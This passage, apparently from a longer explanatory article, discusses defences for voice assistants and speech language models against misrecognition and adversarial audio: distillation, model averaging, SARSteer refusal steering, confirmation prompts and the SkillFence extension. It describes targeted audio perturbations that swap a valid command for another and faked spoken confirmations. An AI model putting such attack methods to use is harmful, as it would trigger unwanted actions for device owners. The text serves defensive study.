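Distillation is a related way to train on recognition errors. A teacher model receives the correct transcript, and a student model is trained to output the same probabilities from the recogniser's version. Adversarial distillation also searches for the inputs on which their outputs differ most, so the student trains on harder cases than random sampling would provide.

This training works best when an error leaves some trace in the text. "By the first item" is an odd request to a shopping assistant, so a text model can learn that "by" probably means "buy". An attacker who chooses the errors can avoid leaving a trace. If an attack changes "turn the kitchen lights off" to "turn the kitchen lights on", the result is a normal command. Nearly everyone whose command is transcribed this way really said "on", so a text model that interpreted it as "off" would nearly always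 be wrong. Training on natural errors should therefore help against untargeted attacks that garble a sentence, but it can do very little against a targeted attack that replaces one valid command with another.

The audio could reveal such a substitution if the perturbation fools the recogniser but not the audio model. Even then, averaging may not be enough. If the text model gives "on" a probability of 95 per cent and the audio model gives "off" 90 per cent, the averages are 52.5 per cent for "on" and 47.5 for "off", so the system still chooses "on". It might be safer to ask the speaker when the two models strongly disagree. An adaptive attacker would try to fool both models at once. Avila and colleagues did not test any attacks.

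Speech language models have no separate text model to retrain, but developers can steer their behaviour. *SARSteer* (2025) adjusts a model's internal vectors so that it refuses harmful requests more often. On Qwen2-Audio, this cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded under a many-step perturbation from 24.4 to 6.0 per cent. The drop is little evidence of resistance to adversarial sound, because the share fell similarly under random noise, from 27.2 to 7.2 per cent. Without the defence, 51.6 per cent of requests succeeded on clean audio, so the perturbation had already made them less successful by making them harder to understand. Better refusals would also not help when the model mishears a harmless command, because it should not refuse a request such as switching on a lamp.

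### Checking before the action

A confirmation prompt lets the speaker check the assistant's interpretation. If the assistant asks "Do you want the kitchen lights on?", a speaker who said "off" will notice the mistake, whether it came from traffic noise, an adversarial sound or the text model. The prompt can also limit an attack on a speech language model, as it did in tests by Chen and colleagues when Voxtral-Mini asked for permission before sending the calendar email.

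Asking users to confirm a command delays it, and people who hear the question too often may say "yes" without listening. It therefore makes sense to reserve prompts for purchases, door locks, messages and other actions that are hard to undo. The question must also be specific, because "Are you sure?" would not reveal that the assistant had misheard. Since an attacker may be able to fake a spoken "yes", a tap on the owner's phone would be safer for the riskiest actions.

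SkillFence, a browser extension that Hooda and colleagues built for Alexa, limits which skills (Alexa's applications) a misheard name can open. It infers which skills a person is likely to want from the websites and phone apps they already use. Someone with Capital One's banking app presumably means the bank when they say its name, even if another skill's name sounds the same. In the researchers' tests, SkillFence secured about 91 per cent of the skills that users would need, with a false-acceptance rate of about 20 per cent. Because its evidence comes from outside the recording, an attacker can't change it by altering the sound. However, SkillFence can only help to choose between skills, and can't determine whether someone wants the kitchen lights on or off.
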